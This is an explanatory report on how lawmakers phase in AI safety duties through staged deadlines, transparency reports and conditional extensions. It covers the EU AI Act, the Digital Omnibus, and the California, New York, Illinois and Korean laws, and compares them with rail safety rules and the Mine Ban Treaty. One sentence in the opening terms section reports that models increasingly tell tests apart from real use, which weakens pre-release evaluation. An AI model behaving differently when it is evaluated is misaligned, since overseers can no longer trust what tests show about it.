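# Staged deadlines, public reporting and conditional extensions for AI safety obligations

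## What are staged deadlines, public reports and conditional extensions meant to do?

Lawmakers use staged deadlines, public reporting and conditional extensions to phase in safety duties. Staged deadlines set different dates for different duties or different parties. Public reporting requires those parties to publish an account of their risks, safeguards and progress, or file one with an authority. A conditional extension gives a party more time only if it meets stated terms, such as a funded plan and progress reports. Arms-control negotiators have used these instruments for decades, including in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty on anti-personnel mines. The European Union has been phasing in the duties of its AI Act since February 2025.

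It is harder to say whether these instruments suit a hazard that people can copy, move and hide. Answering that question requires a few terms from AI.

### Some terms from AI

General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, such as writing text, making images or operating a computer. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of these at a given moment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that governments set up after a 2023 summit, uses a similarly loose definition. A law needs a more precise one, so each law sets its own threshold for who counts as a *frontier developer*, a company that trains such models.

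Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through a network of simple connected units while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strength of each connection to reduce the model's errors. These strengths are called *weights*, and the file that holds them is, for practical purposes, the model. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it and, with enough hardware, run the model without the developer's permission.

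*Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes it as a first filter for finding risky models, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can pose more risk. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty proposals compared in the review would start regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated.

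The alternative is a *capability threshold*, a level of measured ability at which a duty begins, whatever the date. Measuring ability requires *evaluations*, systematic tests of what a model can do, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers consider evaluation an immature science. A small change in a test's wording can change the result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

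*Deployment* means putting a system to use. It is external when customers or the public get access, and internal when the developer's own staff use the system, which may happen months before a release or without one. A duty that begins at release leaves out a period in which the model is already doing work and thieves can already steal its weights.

Many developers also have a *safety framework*, a written policy on which risks they test for and which safeguards they apply at each level. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published or updated one in 2025. Most such arrangements were still voluntary at the time.

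### An invented example

Suppose a legislature requires every frontier developer to secure its model weights to a stated standard within 24 months. By month 12, each developer must reach a *milestone*, an intermediate target on the way to the final deadline. In this case, the milestone is a complete inventory of the copies of its weights and the people who can access them. Each year, the developer must also publish a *transparency report* on its risks, safeguards and progress. If it can't finish in time, it may apply for an extension, which the regulator will grant only if it submits a funded plan for finishing the work.

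The rule might enter into force within days of passage, but its *application date*, the day the main duty becomes binding, is month 24. People often confuse the two dates, and a company can truthfully call a law "in force" before it requires anything of the company.

A competent drafter would also address five other matters. If the standard is unfinished at month 24, the legislature may want the duty to wait for it, but then it needs a *long-stop date*, the latest date on which the duty takes effect, whatever is still missing. It must also decide whether to grant a *legacy exemption*, which frees systems already on the market from the new duty, temporarily or indefinitely. If someone steals the weights in month 9, a yearly report comes too late, so the developer also owes an *incident report*, a notice to an authority within hours or days of a serious event. The law also needs *verification*,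 a check by somebody other than the developer that the developer's declarations are true and complete. All of this takes *resourcing*, which means money, staff, technical means, and outside services such as auditors and standards.

### Why lawmakers stage duties, and what the delay costs

The legislature could demand full security tomorrow, but the usual objection is that nobody could comply. In *On Compliance*, an influential article on why states keep or break treaties, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that deliberate cheating is the less common cause of a breach, and that parties often lack the means to do what they promised. They offered this as a working assumption, since no one can measure compliance across all treaties. They also argued that large social and economic changes take time whether or not a treaty allows for it, so sensible negotiators write the transition into the text.

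Research inside companies supports the same conclusion. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a 2026 review of five years of empirical studies, warns that rules which ignore an organisation's capacity tend to produce symbolic compliance, in which staff write the documents that satisfy the regulator but work as before. But the review also finds that companies often start to formalise their practices only when they expect scrutiny. A developer that wants time to build capacity will therefore build some of it only once a deadline is approaching.

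The hazard continues while a deadline is pending. In 2008 the US Congress required railroads to install positive train control, a system that slows or stops a train when its crew is not operating it safely, by the end of 2015. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people and injuring more than 200. Safety experts thought the system would have prevented the derailment, according to *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension* (2015) in the trade paper Transport Topics. The deadline was still seven months away, so no railroad had missed it. The interval is arguably worse in the invented example, because a developer that secures its weights after a theft cannot retrieve the stolen copy, whereas a railroad that installs the system late is protected from then on.

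Lawmakers also stage duties because regulators are not ready. *Recital 179* of the AI Act explains that bans on the gravest uses came first because their risks were unacceptable, while the main duties had to wait until the bodies that supervise and certify were working. Those bodies were not ready in time, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. The regulation attributes a heavier burden than expected to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. Governments also got another year to set up the supervised test settings required in each member state. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study of these settings, had described governments with under a year left to draft and pass primary legislation, staff the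 scheme and open it.

It is reasonable to wait until parties are ready, but doing so also lets deadlines slip. This happened with American railroads. By 2015, about two-thirds of them needed one to five more years, and the big freight carriers were warning of crippling disruption if the deadline stayed in place. Congress moved it to the end of 2018 "amid reports that no railroad could meet the deadline", according to John Thune, who chaired a U.S. Senate hearing on the matter in 2018. A legislature can hardly punish anyone for being late when nearly everyone is, so a party that suspects most others will be late has less reason to hurry.

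A third argument for stages is that experience with the early ones can inform the later ones. Chayes and Chayes note that treaty members often start with light duties and add heavier ones as they gain experience. European states agreed in 1979 only to cooperate on cross-border air pollution, then accepted limits on sulphur in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. *The Last Vote*, a 2025 proposal for governing language models, would spend its first two years on pilots in low-risk settings, partly to find out what compliance costs. Stages are appealing for AI because lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for firm evidence leave the public exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

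But a stage yields lessons only if it takes effect. *MARLA*, a 2026 paper on how regulators learn under the AI Act, notes that the duties postponed by the Digital Omnibus would have generated most of the formal evidence from conformity assessments, the checks that a system meets the law's requirements. That evidence does not yet exist in mature form. Postponing a duty in order to know more therefore also delays the knowledge that comes only from applying it.

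The remaining reason for staging deadlines is political, in that reluctant parties will accept a later deadline when they would refuse an immediate one. *The Last Vote* treats this reluctance, rather than any technical problem, as the main obstacle in AI, and expects early successes to build the coalition for later stages. Chayes and Chayes saw light initial duties as necessary for wide membership, and acknowledged the complaint that treaties end up requiring only what the least willing parties will accept.

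Extra time can also help reluctant providers avoid new obligations. Under the Digital Omnibus, a provider that lawfully puts a single unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date may keep selling units of that type and model without new obligations, unless the design changes significantly. The European Union said the exemption was meant to provide legal clarity and time to adapt, but it also gives a provider with a nearly finished product an incentive to ship one unit early. Nobody can yet say how many will, since the relevant dates are in December 2027 and August 2028. The same regulation has a tighter exemption for providers whose generative AI was on the market before 2 August 2026, which gave them only four months to start marking its output.

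These drawbacks differ between parts of a duty, so lawmakers can set a separate deadline for each part. In the weight-security example, a developer needs only days to reduce the number of employees who may copy the file, but years to rebuild a data centre. If a legislature allows 24 months for both, it accepts a good deal of risk by delaying the limits on copying, and the delay does not improve developers' capacity to comply.

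### How the instruments depend on each other

The railroads also show what reporting adds. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Federal Railroad Administration was not monitoring individual railroads well enough, according to Transport Topics. Congress then extended the deadline for all of them.

The new arrangement distinguished more finely between railroads. GAO testimony from 2018 describes 40 railroads that were subject to the duty and filed quarterly progress reports. Their deadline was the end of that year, with up to two more years for those that met criteria in the statute. Auditors could now compare the work each railroad had left with the time remaining. The regulator estimated that field testing, one of the milestones, takes at least a year, and 14 commuter railroads planned to begin it with less than a year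 to go. From such comparisons, GAO calculated that between 7 and 19 commuter railroads might neither finish their milestones nor qualify for one common type of extension. The range is wide partly because the regulator could set alternative criteria. About three months before the deadline, the regulator's latest quarterly report listed nine railroads as at risk of not qualifying.

Public reports let people outside a company see whether it is meeting its milestones. Without milestones, a company could fill its reports with activity and readers would have nothing to measure it against. A regulator considering an extension needs both, because it has to judge whether the applicant tried, how much work is left and whether the new date is believable. In the railroad case, the regulator had to grant the extension to any applicant that met the criteria, as GAO noted in a later report. The regulator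 had so little discretion that the outcome depended on how Congress wrote the criteria and whether the reported facts were true.

Accurate reports and milestones met on time show only that a party did what the rule required. Chayes and Chayes recall that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed. A developer could likewise meet a weak security standard on time, report this honestly, and still have its model weights stolen.

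### Who is bound, and whether the duty ever ends

A treaty binds states, which is enough when only states do what it restricts. Only states test nuclear weapons, so even a poor state can comply with a ban on atmospheric tests by not testing. A treaty to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent requires more, because power companies and drivers produce the sulphur. The state has to pass a law, write regulations and enforce them, and it may count as compliant once the law is passed, regardless of actual emissions. Capable governments also fail at enforcement. Inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, despite export controls in both countries.

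Companies hold most frontier weights, so a treaty on securing them would work like the sulphur treaty, with one schedule for states to legislate and another for developers to comply. Giving a state extra time could then delay the duty even for developers that are ready. A national law such as the invented one needs no schedule for states, but it covers only companies within that country's jurisdiction. The researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review prefer agreements between states partly because of this limit and partly because they fear that governments competing with one another will neglect safety.

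Duties also differ in whether they can be completed. Under START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, the United States and the Soviet Union were to reduce their arsenals over seven years, in phases of three, two and two years. With a duty like this, inspectors can count the weapons that remain, and an official considering an extension can look at that count and at how fast the applicant is destroying them. Spending on destruction also ends eventually, although a promise not to rebuild continues.

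Keeping a model safe has no such end. Attackers improve, staff leave, and the developer trains new models with new weights to protect. In the invented example, the duty starts at month 24, and a report filed then is weak evidence about month 30. A funded plan that covers new equipment but not the people who run it would satisfy a regulator for only a year or so. Extra time also has different consequences. A state that destroys its last missile two years late still ends up with none, but if a developer guards its weights poorly for two more years, later diligence can't undo the exposure during that time.

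Some AI duties seem to have an end point, such as an order to delete a particular model. But even if the developer wipes its own servers and lets inspectors check them, it can't show that no copy exists somewhere else.

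## Which AI safety duties already have dates, and whom do they bind?

The European Union, South Korea and three American states have enacted AI safety duties with set dates. The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It binds *providers*, who develop a model or system and put it on the EU market, and *deployers*, who use a system in their work. The laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) bind only frontier developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act binds businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that rely on it.

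The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first duties applied six months later. Most of its dates are in Articles 111 and 113, which the Digital Omnibus amended on 27 July 2026. The amending text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces both articles as amended. The EU dates below follow the amended articles, and the New York and Illinois dates follow law firms' summaries of the statutes.

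| Duty | Whom it binds | Application date | When penalties can begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: bans on the gravest uses | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | Penalty rules from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU: duties for general-purpose models | Providers of models new to the market since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: the same duties, older models | Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
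| EU: marking AI-generated content | Providers of generative systems new to the market since 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: the same duty, older systems | Providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| EU: ban on AI for sexual deepfakes without consent and child abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
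| EU: high-risk systems in sensitive fields | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| EU: high-risk systems inside regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53: safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: similar duties | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
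| Illinois SB 315: incident reports | Frontier developers | Probably 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: safety frameworks and yearly independent audits | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 (audits later for developers that qualify later) | 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act: labelling and safety duties | Businesses that develop or offer AI | 22 January 2026 | Not before January 2027, under a grace period |

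The EU sets a separate date for each of the two parts of its high-risk category. One part covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The other covers AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Machinery now follows its own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by 2 August 2028.

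### Dates that are unclear or could still move

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois law takes effect. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives 1 January 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives 1 January 2027, with transparency reports and audits starting a year later. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives January 2027 as the start of incident reporting. The earlier date is probably right, because Illinois bills passed before June normally take effect the following January, and the legislature passed this one on 29 May 2026. Cooley's date fits the main duties, but a developer that relied on it for everything could fail to report incidents for a year.

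Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) quotes her objection that the original bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the law closer to California's, cut the penalties and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Developers must register from November 2026, according to *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026).

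Federal policy also makes state deadlines uncertain. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws if they impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one or a court could block one, so developers have to prepare for deadlines that may disappear. Under New York's law, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk.

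### Staging by type of duty

The AI Act started with bans. Most bans need little lead time because a company can comply by not doing something. The ban that the Omnibus added in July 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, is more demanding. A provider that markets a system for this purpose can stop at once, but the ban also covers a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material if the provider has no reasonable safeguards in place. Such safeguards take engineering work. Examples in the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) include cleaned training data, training the model to refuse, and filters on its output.

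Providers got about four months to comply with the ban on "nudification" apps. Lawmakers gave providers of high-risk systems far longer, and the difficulty of the work can't fully explain the difference. According to the recitals, the spread of these apps creates an urgent need for a ban. As with the first bans, lawmakers set the date partly by how serious the harm is.

The deadlines for high-risk duties have moved the furthest. The Omnibus postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for AI inside regulated products. This shortened the gap between the two deadlines from a year to eight months, so a company that sells both kinds of system will have less time to apply what it learns from the first deadline to the second.

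Illinois's independent audits begin in 2028, two years after California's first reports came due, and neither California nor New York requires audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors need something to audit, so it makes sense for audits to start later than reporting. But the Illinois duty to publish a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so Illinois law alone would give developers no time to put a framework into practice before the audits start. Large developers that operate in California have had to publish a framework since January 2026, however, which will help Illinois auditors.

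None of these laws contains a duty quite like the invented one on model weights, with a stated standard and a 24-month deadline. The closest is in the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. In Illinois, a large developer's framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, as Skadden reports in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must also follow the framework, but it chooses much of what it commits to.

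### Staging by size of developer

The three state laws use the same two tests. A frontier developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers have some duties, such as publishing a basic transparency report, but only large ones have the heavier duties. Crowell & Moring point out that the Illinois law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

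The three state laws set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the AI Act's. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses *systemic risk* and so carries the heaviest duties. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would normally fall under those duties in Europe but under none of the three state laws.

The revenue test also creates a delay. Suppose a developer has already trained a large enough model and its revenue passes $500 million for the first time during 2028. It would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. Under the Illinois law, the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. This developer's duty would therefore begin around 1 April 2029, when its model may have been in use for more than a year.

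The argument for a revenue test is that a large company can afford compliance staff and auditors, while a small one might have to take engineers off safety work to write reports. New York's legislature found this persuasive enough to replace a compute test with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster describe in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Training a model of this size is so expensive that few small companies will attempt it, but a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could do so and still count as small, though its model's weights would be as useful to thieves as a large company's.

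Small frontier developers may also have duties that they can breach without penalty. Davis Polk describe New York's financial regulator and Attorney General as enforcing the law against large frontier developers. California's civil penalties also apply only to large developers. A smaller developer in either state can therefore fail to file a required incident report without facing a civil penalty under the frontier law, for as long as its revenue stays low.

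The EU sets the same deadline for small and large providers of the same kind of system, which is an advantage for safety. It eases the burden on small and medium-sized providers in other ways, for example by letting them meet some quality-management requirements in a simplified way and by capping their fines lower. But a small provider still has to be ready by the deadline, and help with paperwork won't necessarily make its engineering any faster.

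### Staging by whether the system is new

The AI Act's rules for existing systems depend on the type of system. Its bans don't exempt them, so deployers had to stop using banned systems in February 2025, even ones bought years before. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Older generative systems get only their four extra months, while older high-risk systems can stay exempt indefinitely if their design doesn't change much.

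That open-ended exemption does not cover high-risk systems designed for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The EU's own large databases, such as those it uses for migration and border control, have until 31 December 2030 if their AI components were in place before August 2027. These databases can affect whether someone may enter a country, and they have some of the latest deadlines in the Act. Public bodies replace such systems slowly, which explains the date but also means that people will be subject to the old ones for years.

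The two-year exemption for general-purpose models probably matters less commercially, because developers replace their leading models within months and a new model gets no extra time. By August 2027, many models from before August 2025 will have left the market. The exemption matters more for models whose developers published the weights, since users can keep running their copies after the developer has replaced the model. A provider may be able to write the missing documentation for such a model in 2027, but it cannot add safeguards to copies it no longer controls.

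Illinois also distinguishes between new and existing models, though less explicitly. According to Skadden, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A model that the developer deployed in December 2027 and did not substantially modify afterward would not trigger that duty. The law would still apply to the model through the safety framework, which covers the developer's practices more generally, and California's earlier reporting duty would cover most such models anyway.

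### Staging by the gap between a duty and its penalty

In the EU, the bans began to apply to companies on 2 February 2025, 18 months before enforcement began. The general rules on penalties applied from 2 August 2025, by which time member states had to designate authorities and adopt penalty laws. But the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the start of enforcement, at both national and EU level, to 2 August 2026.

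Duties on providers of new general-purpose models applied a year before the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, could enforce them. From 2 August 2025, a provider had to notify the Commission when it knew it was developing one of the most advanced models, and had to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, as the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Until it could enforce these duties, the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

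On 2 August 2026, the Office gained the power to fine providers, demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a provider to reduce risks, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office is the body best placed to check compliance, but for the first year it had to rely on what providers were willing to show it, so it is hard to say how well they complied.

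Consider a provider that released a new model in September 2025 without assessing its risks. It was breaking the law from the day of release, but it faced no fine from the Commission. Three things could still make the breach costly:

- If the breach continued into August 2026, the provider became exposed to a fine immediately, with no further period in which to put things right. The Commission probably couldn't punish it for the earlier months, given the general rule against retroactive penalties, but it could act on the continuing breach.
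- Some of the work is hard to do late. A provider that kept poor records of its training in 2025 may struggle to reconstruct them a year later. Customers who build products on the model may also need its documentation for their own compliance, and they don't have to wait for the regulator before asking.
- Early cooperation can reduce a later fine. Under *Article 101*, as the European Commission publishes it, the Commission must take account of commitments that a provider made in a code of practice. A company that signed during the year without penalties therefore has something to show for it.

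Companies can also benefit from delaying compliance. From February 2025, the AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. On 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began, the Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures that support the development of literacy. Companies that had ignored the stricter duty never faced enforcement of it and avoided the costs borne by those that had complied promptly. Companies that prepared for the high-risk duties by August 2026 likewise bore costs they could have deferred, because lawmakers postponed the date.

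There is some evidence that large providers act before anyone can fine them. The Commission reported that most of the relevant providers had signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI and were implementing it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. But the Commission was describing its own programme, and a signature is weak evidence of what a company does internally. These companies also expect to deal with the AI Office for many years. A provider that planned to leave the European market, or doubted that the Office would ever act, would have much less reason to comply.

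The regulator may not act very differently at first when penalties become available. CADE reports that the AI Office expected to continue and intensify its discussions with companies after August 2026, and to use formal powers where discussion proves insufficient. The date in the table is the first day the Commission may fine a provider, but a fine could come much later or not at all.

South Korea lets its government decide how long to wait between applying the duties and fining companies that breach them. The AI Basic Act applied from 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would hold back fines for at least a year. Korean companies therefore know the earliest date on which fines could begin, but not whether the ministry will extend the grace period. In the EU, the statute sets the date on which fines become possible, and changing it takes an amendment. Korea's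 flexibility helps if companies need more guidance, but it also gives them a reason to lobby for a longer grace period.

New York chose to start the duties and their enforcement together, in January 2027, after amendments gave developers more time to prepare. This avoids a period in which law-abiding companies pay for compliance and others don't. However, New York has no legal claim to a developer's reports before then, whereas the EU could at least tell providers in 2025 that they were already bound.

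### What remains voluntary

Companies choose whether to sign the EU's codes of practice, but the underlying duties bind them either way. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports more than 180 organisations on the first list of signatories to a code on marking AI-generated content. The recitals of the Omnibus describe the codes' legal effect as limited, because a company that follows one is not presumed to comply with the law. A provider may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the Commission can still check whether the provider complies.

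The most prominent US federal AI safety commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit (2026) in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

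The accord and the Illinois law both cover auditing. If the signatories hire external auditors soon, those auditors will have some experience by January 2028, when Illinois makes yearly audits compulsory for large frontier developers. A signatory that waits until then would break its promise to the White House but would not break the law. Developers outside the accord have made no such promise.

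## What happened when the Mine Ban Treaty combined deadlines, reports and extensions?

AI safety obligations are too new for us to know how many developers will finish slow, expensive work by a deadline, or how they would use extra time, but the Mine Ban Treaty has a record going back to 1999. Its members promise never to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. They also promise to destroy the mines they own and clear the mines in their land. They can get extra time only for clearance.

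### The timetable

Lebanon, the newest member, is an example of how the schedule works. It joined on 1 May 2026 and became bound on 1 November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). The ban on using mines applied from that day. Lebanon's other dates can be worked out from the treaty text.

| Article | Duty | Time allowed | Lebanon's date | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
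| 7 | First transparency report | 180 days | 30 April 2027 | None |
| 7 | Yearly reports | By 30 April each year | From 2028 | None |
| 4 | Destroy stockpiles | Four years | 1 November 2030 | None |
| 5 | Clear all mined land | Ten years | 1 November 2036 | Up to ten years at a time, renewable |

Article 5 requires each member to clear its mined land, which can take decades. In the meantime, the member must mark and fence the mined areas it knows of as soon as possible, and keep civilians out until clearance is finished.

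Article 6 gives every member the right to seek help and requires members "in a position to do so" to provide it. It sets no amounts and, unlike the ozone treaty, creates no fund, so a poor state with many mines depends on what donors choose to give.

In their reports, governments list their mine stockpiles, the location of mined areas and their progress in destroying the mines in both. The UN Secretary-General passes the reports to all the other members, but the treaty has no standing inspectorate to check them. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask for clarification under Article 8 through the Secretary-General, and the other state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the members can vote at a meeting to send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. The members can ask a state to correct the problem, but they can't fine it.

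### How a state gets more time

A state that can't finish clearance in time must tell the other members how long it needs and why. Its request has to describe the work done so far, the financial and technical means available for the rest, the obstacles, and the effects of delay on people, the economy and the environment. A state asking for another extension must also explain what it did during the previous one.

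A state applying for an extension under the treaty must disclose its means, but it doesn't need to have the money already. The members can approve a plan that depends on donations nobody has promised. In December 2025, for example, they called Zimbabwe's plan workable but noted that it depended on stable international funding, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), the official record of that year's meeting of members.

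A committee of four member states (Algeria, Norway, Thailand and the United Kingdom in 2025) analyses each extension request. Under a procedure that members agreed in 2006, a state should apply at least nine months before the annual meeting, so that the committee has time to question it and write the analysis. The treaty's members then decide by a majority of those present and voting.

In December 2025 the treaty's members granted all 14 extension requests, 12 of them unanimously. They appear never to have refused one outright in earlier years either. But they sometimes grant less time than a state asks for. Tajikistan applied in mid-October and Senegal in early November, too late for any analysis. Members gave each one year and asked for a detailed application by 31 March 2026. Senegal had asked for three years, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), a summary of the yearly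 survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups.

### Cambodia's three extensions

TRT World's *UN chief Guterres, Pope Francis call for end of anti-personnel land mines* (2024) reports that decades of war, which ended in 1998, left Cambodia with an estimated 4 to 6 million mines and unexploded munitions. The treaty took effect for Cambodia in January 2000 and gave it ten years to finish clearance. The other members extended the January 2010 deadline by ten years, then by almost six more, to the end of 2025. A third extension runs to 31 December 2030, which brings the total time allowed to 31 years.

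When the members granted the second extension in 2019, they recorded Cambodia's commitment to finish within it. In December 2025 they noted that Cambodia had not finished, commended its progress, and accepted its projection that it needed five more years. The published version of Cambodia's third request is dated 7 April 2025 on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention website, a little under eight months before the meeting. This was also later than the procedure allows, but the committee still had time to produce an analysis, dated 6 November.

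As terms of the extension, the members asked Cambodia for updated work plans by 30 April 2027 and 30 April 2029, each with a list of all known or suspected mined areas, yearly projections of which organisation would deal with which area, and a matching budget. They also asked for a progress report every April. But they worded these requests politely, saying that the convention "would benefit from" the documents, and nothing in the decision ends the extension early if Cambodia fails to send them.

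The plan also depends on Thailand, because some of the remaining mines lie along the border between the two countries. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines there, which Cambodia denied. By December, Cambodia had suspended its survey operations. Because the treaty's members supervise one another, the dispute also made both countries' committee roles awkward. The United Kingdom presented the analysis of Cambodia's request, presumably because Thailand was chairing the committee that analyses requests. Cambodia held a seat on the committee that deals with compliance, which was talking to both governments about mines that had injured Thai soldiers. At the December meeting, the treaty's members took note of both countries' views and did not decide to send a fact-finding mission.

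Cambodia did make a lot of progress in its extra years, however. Its prime minister, Hun Manet, said in 2024 that casualties had fallen from more than 4,300 in 1996 to fewer than 100 a year over the previous decade. He was speaking for his own government, and the end of the war accounts for some of the fall, but independent figures also show a large clearance programme. Cambodia and Croatia together accounted for 75% of all the land cleared worldwide in 2023, according to Landmine Monitor figures reported by TRT World. The other members would probably have gained little by refusing Cambodia more time, though they could have tied the extension to firmer terms.

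### What members finished

Members have been far better at destroying stockpiles than at clearing land. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), which contributed to the report, *Landmine Monitor 2026* counts 94 countries that have finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines. Of the treaty's 162 members, 157 report that they have no stockpile.

Greece missed its March 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpiled mines, and Ukraine missed its deadline in June 2010. Both still had stockpiled mines in 2026. Greece began sending its mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the process stopped in 2025. At the December meeting, Greece gave the other members milestones for finishing. Ukraine is at war and has been producing new mines.

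Progress on clearance has been slower. In 2014 the members set a goal of clearing all their land by 2025. Landmine Monitor's 2025 edition found that only five had finished since then, and that 26 of the 32 states with clearance deadlines had been clearing mines for 20 years or more. Croatia became the sixth when it declared itself finished in March 2026. It had needed extensions after its original 2009 deadline, so at least some extensions end in completion. Human Rights Watch reports that 32 states have finished since 1999. The mine-clearance charity MAG counted 33 even before Croatia, in *2025 clearing the mines report out now* (2025), and the reason for the difference isn't clear from the published figures.

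Stockpiles would probably have been destroyed faster than mined land was cleared under any deadline, because the two jobs are so different. An army generally knows where its stockpile is and how many mines it contains. Clearance teams may have no records, and teams in Angola have reported mines with so little metal that detectors can miss them. The treaty is therefore not a fair test of whether the stockpile duty did better because its deadline could not be extended.

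A state can report releasing a large area of land, meaning that it declared the land safe, in a year when its deminers cleared little. Members reported releasing about 1,115 square kilometres in 2024, about 80% of it through non-technical survey. In these surveys, investigators study records and interview residents, and conclude that an area has no mines without anyone having to clear it. The surveys are useful because farmers can return to land that was never dangerous. The area that members physically cleared fell sharply in 2024, and Landmine Monitor found no satisfactory explanation. In 2025 the total area that members declared safe fell too, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), which draws on the Monitor's 2026 edition.

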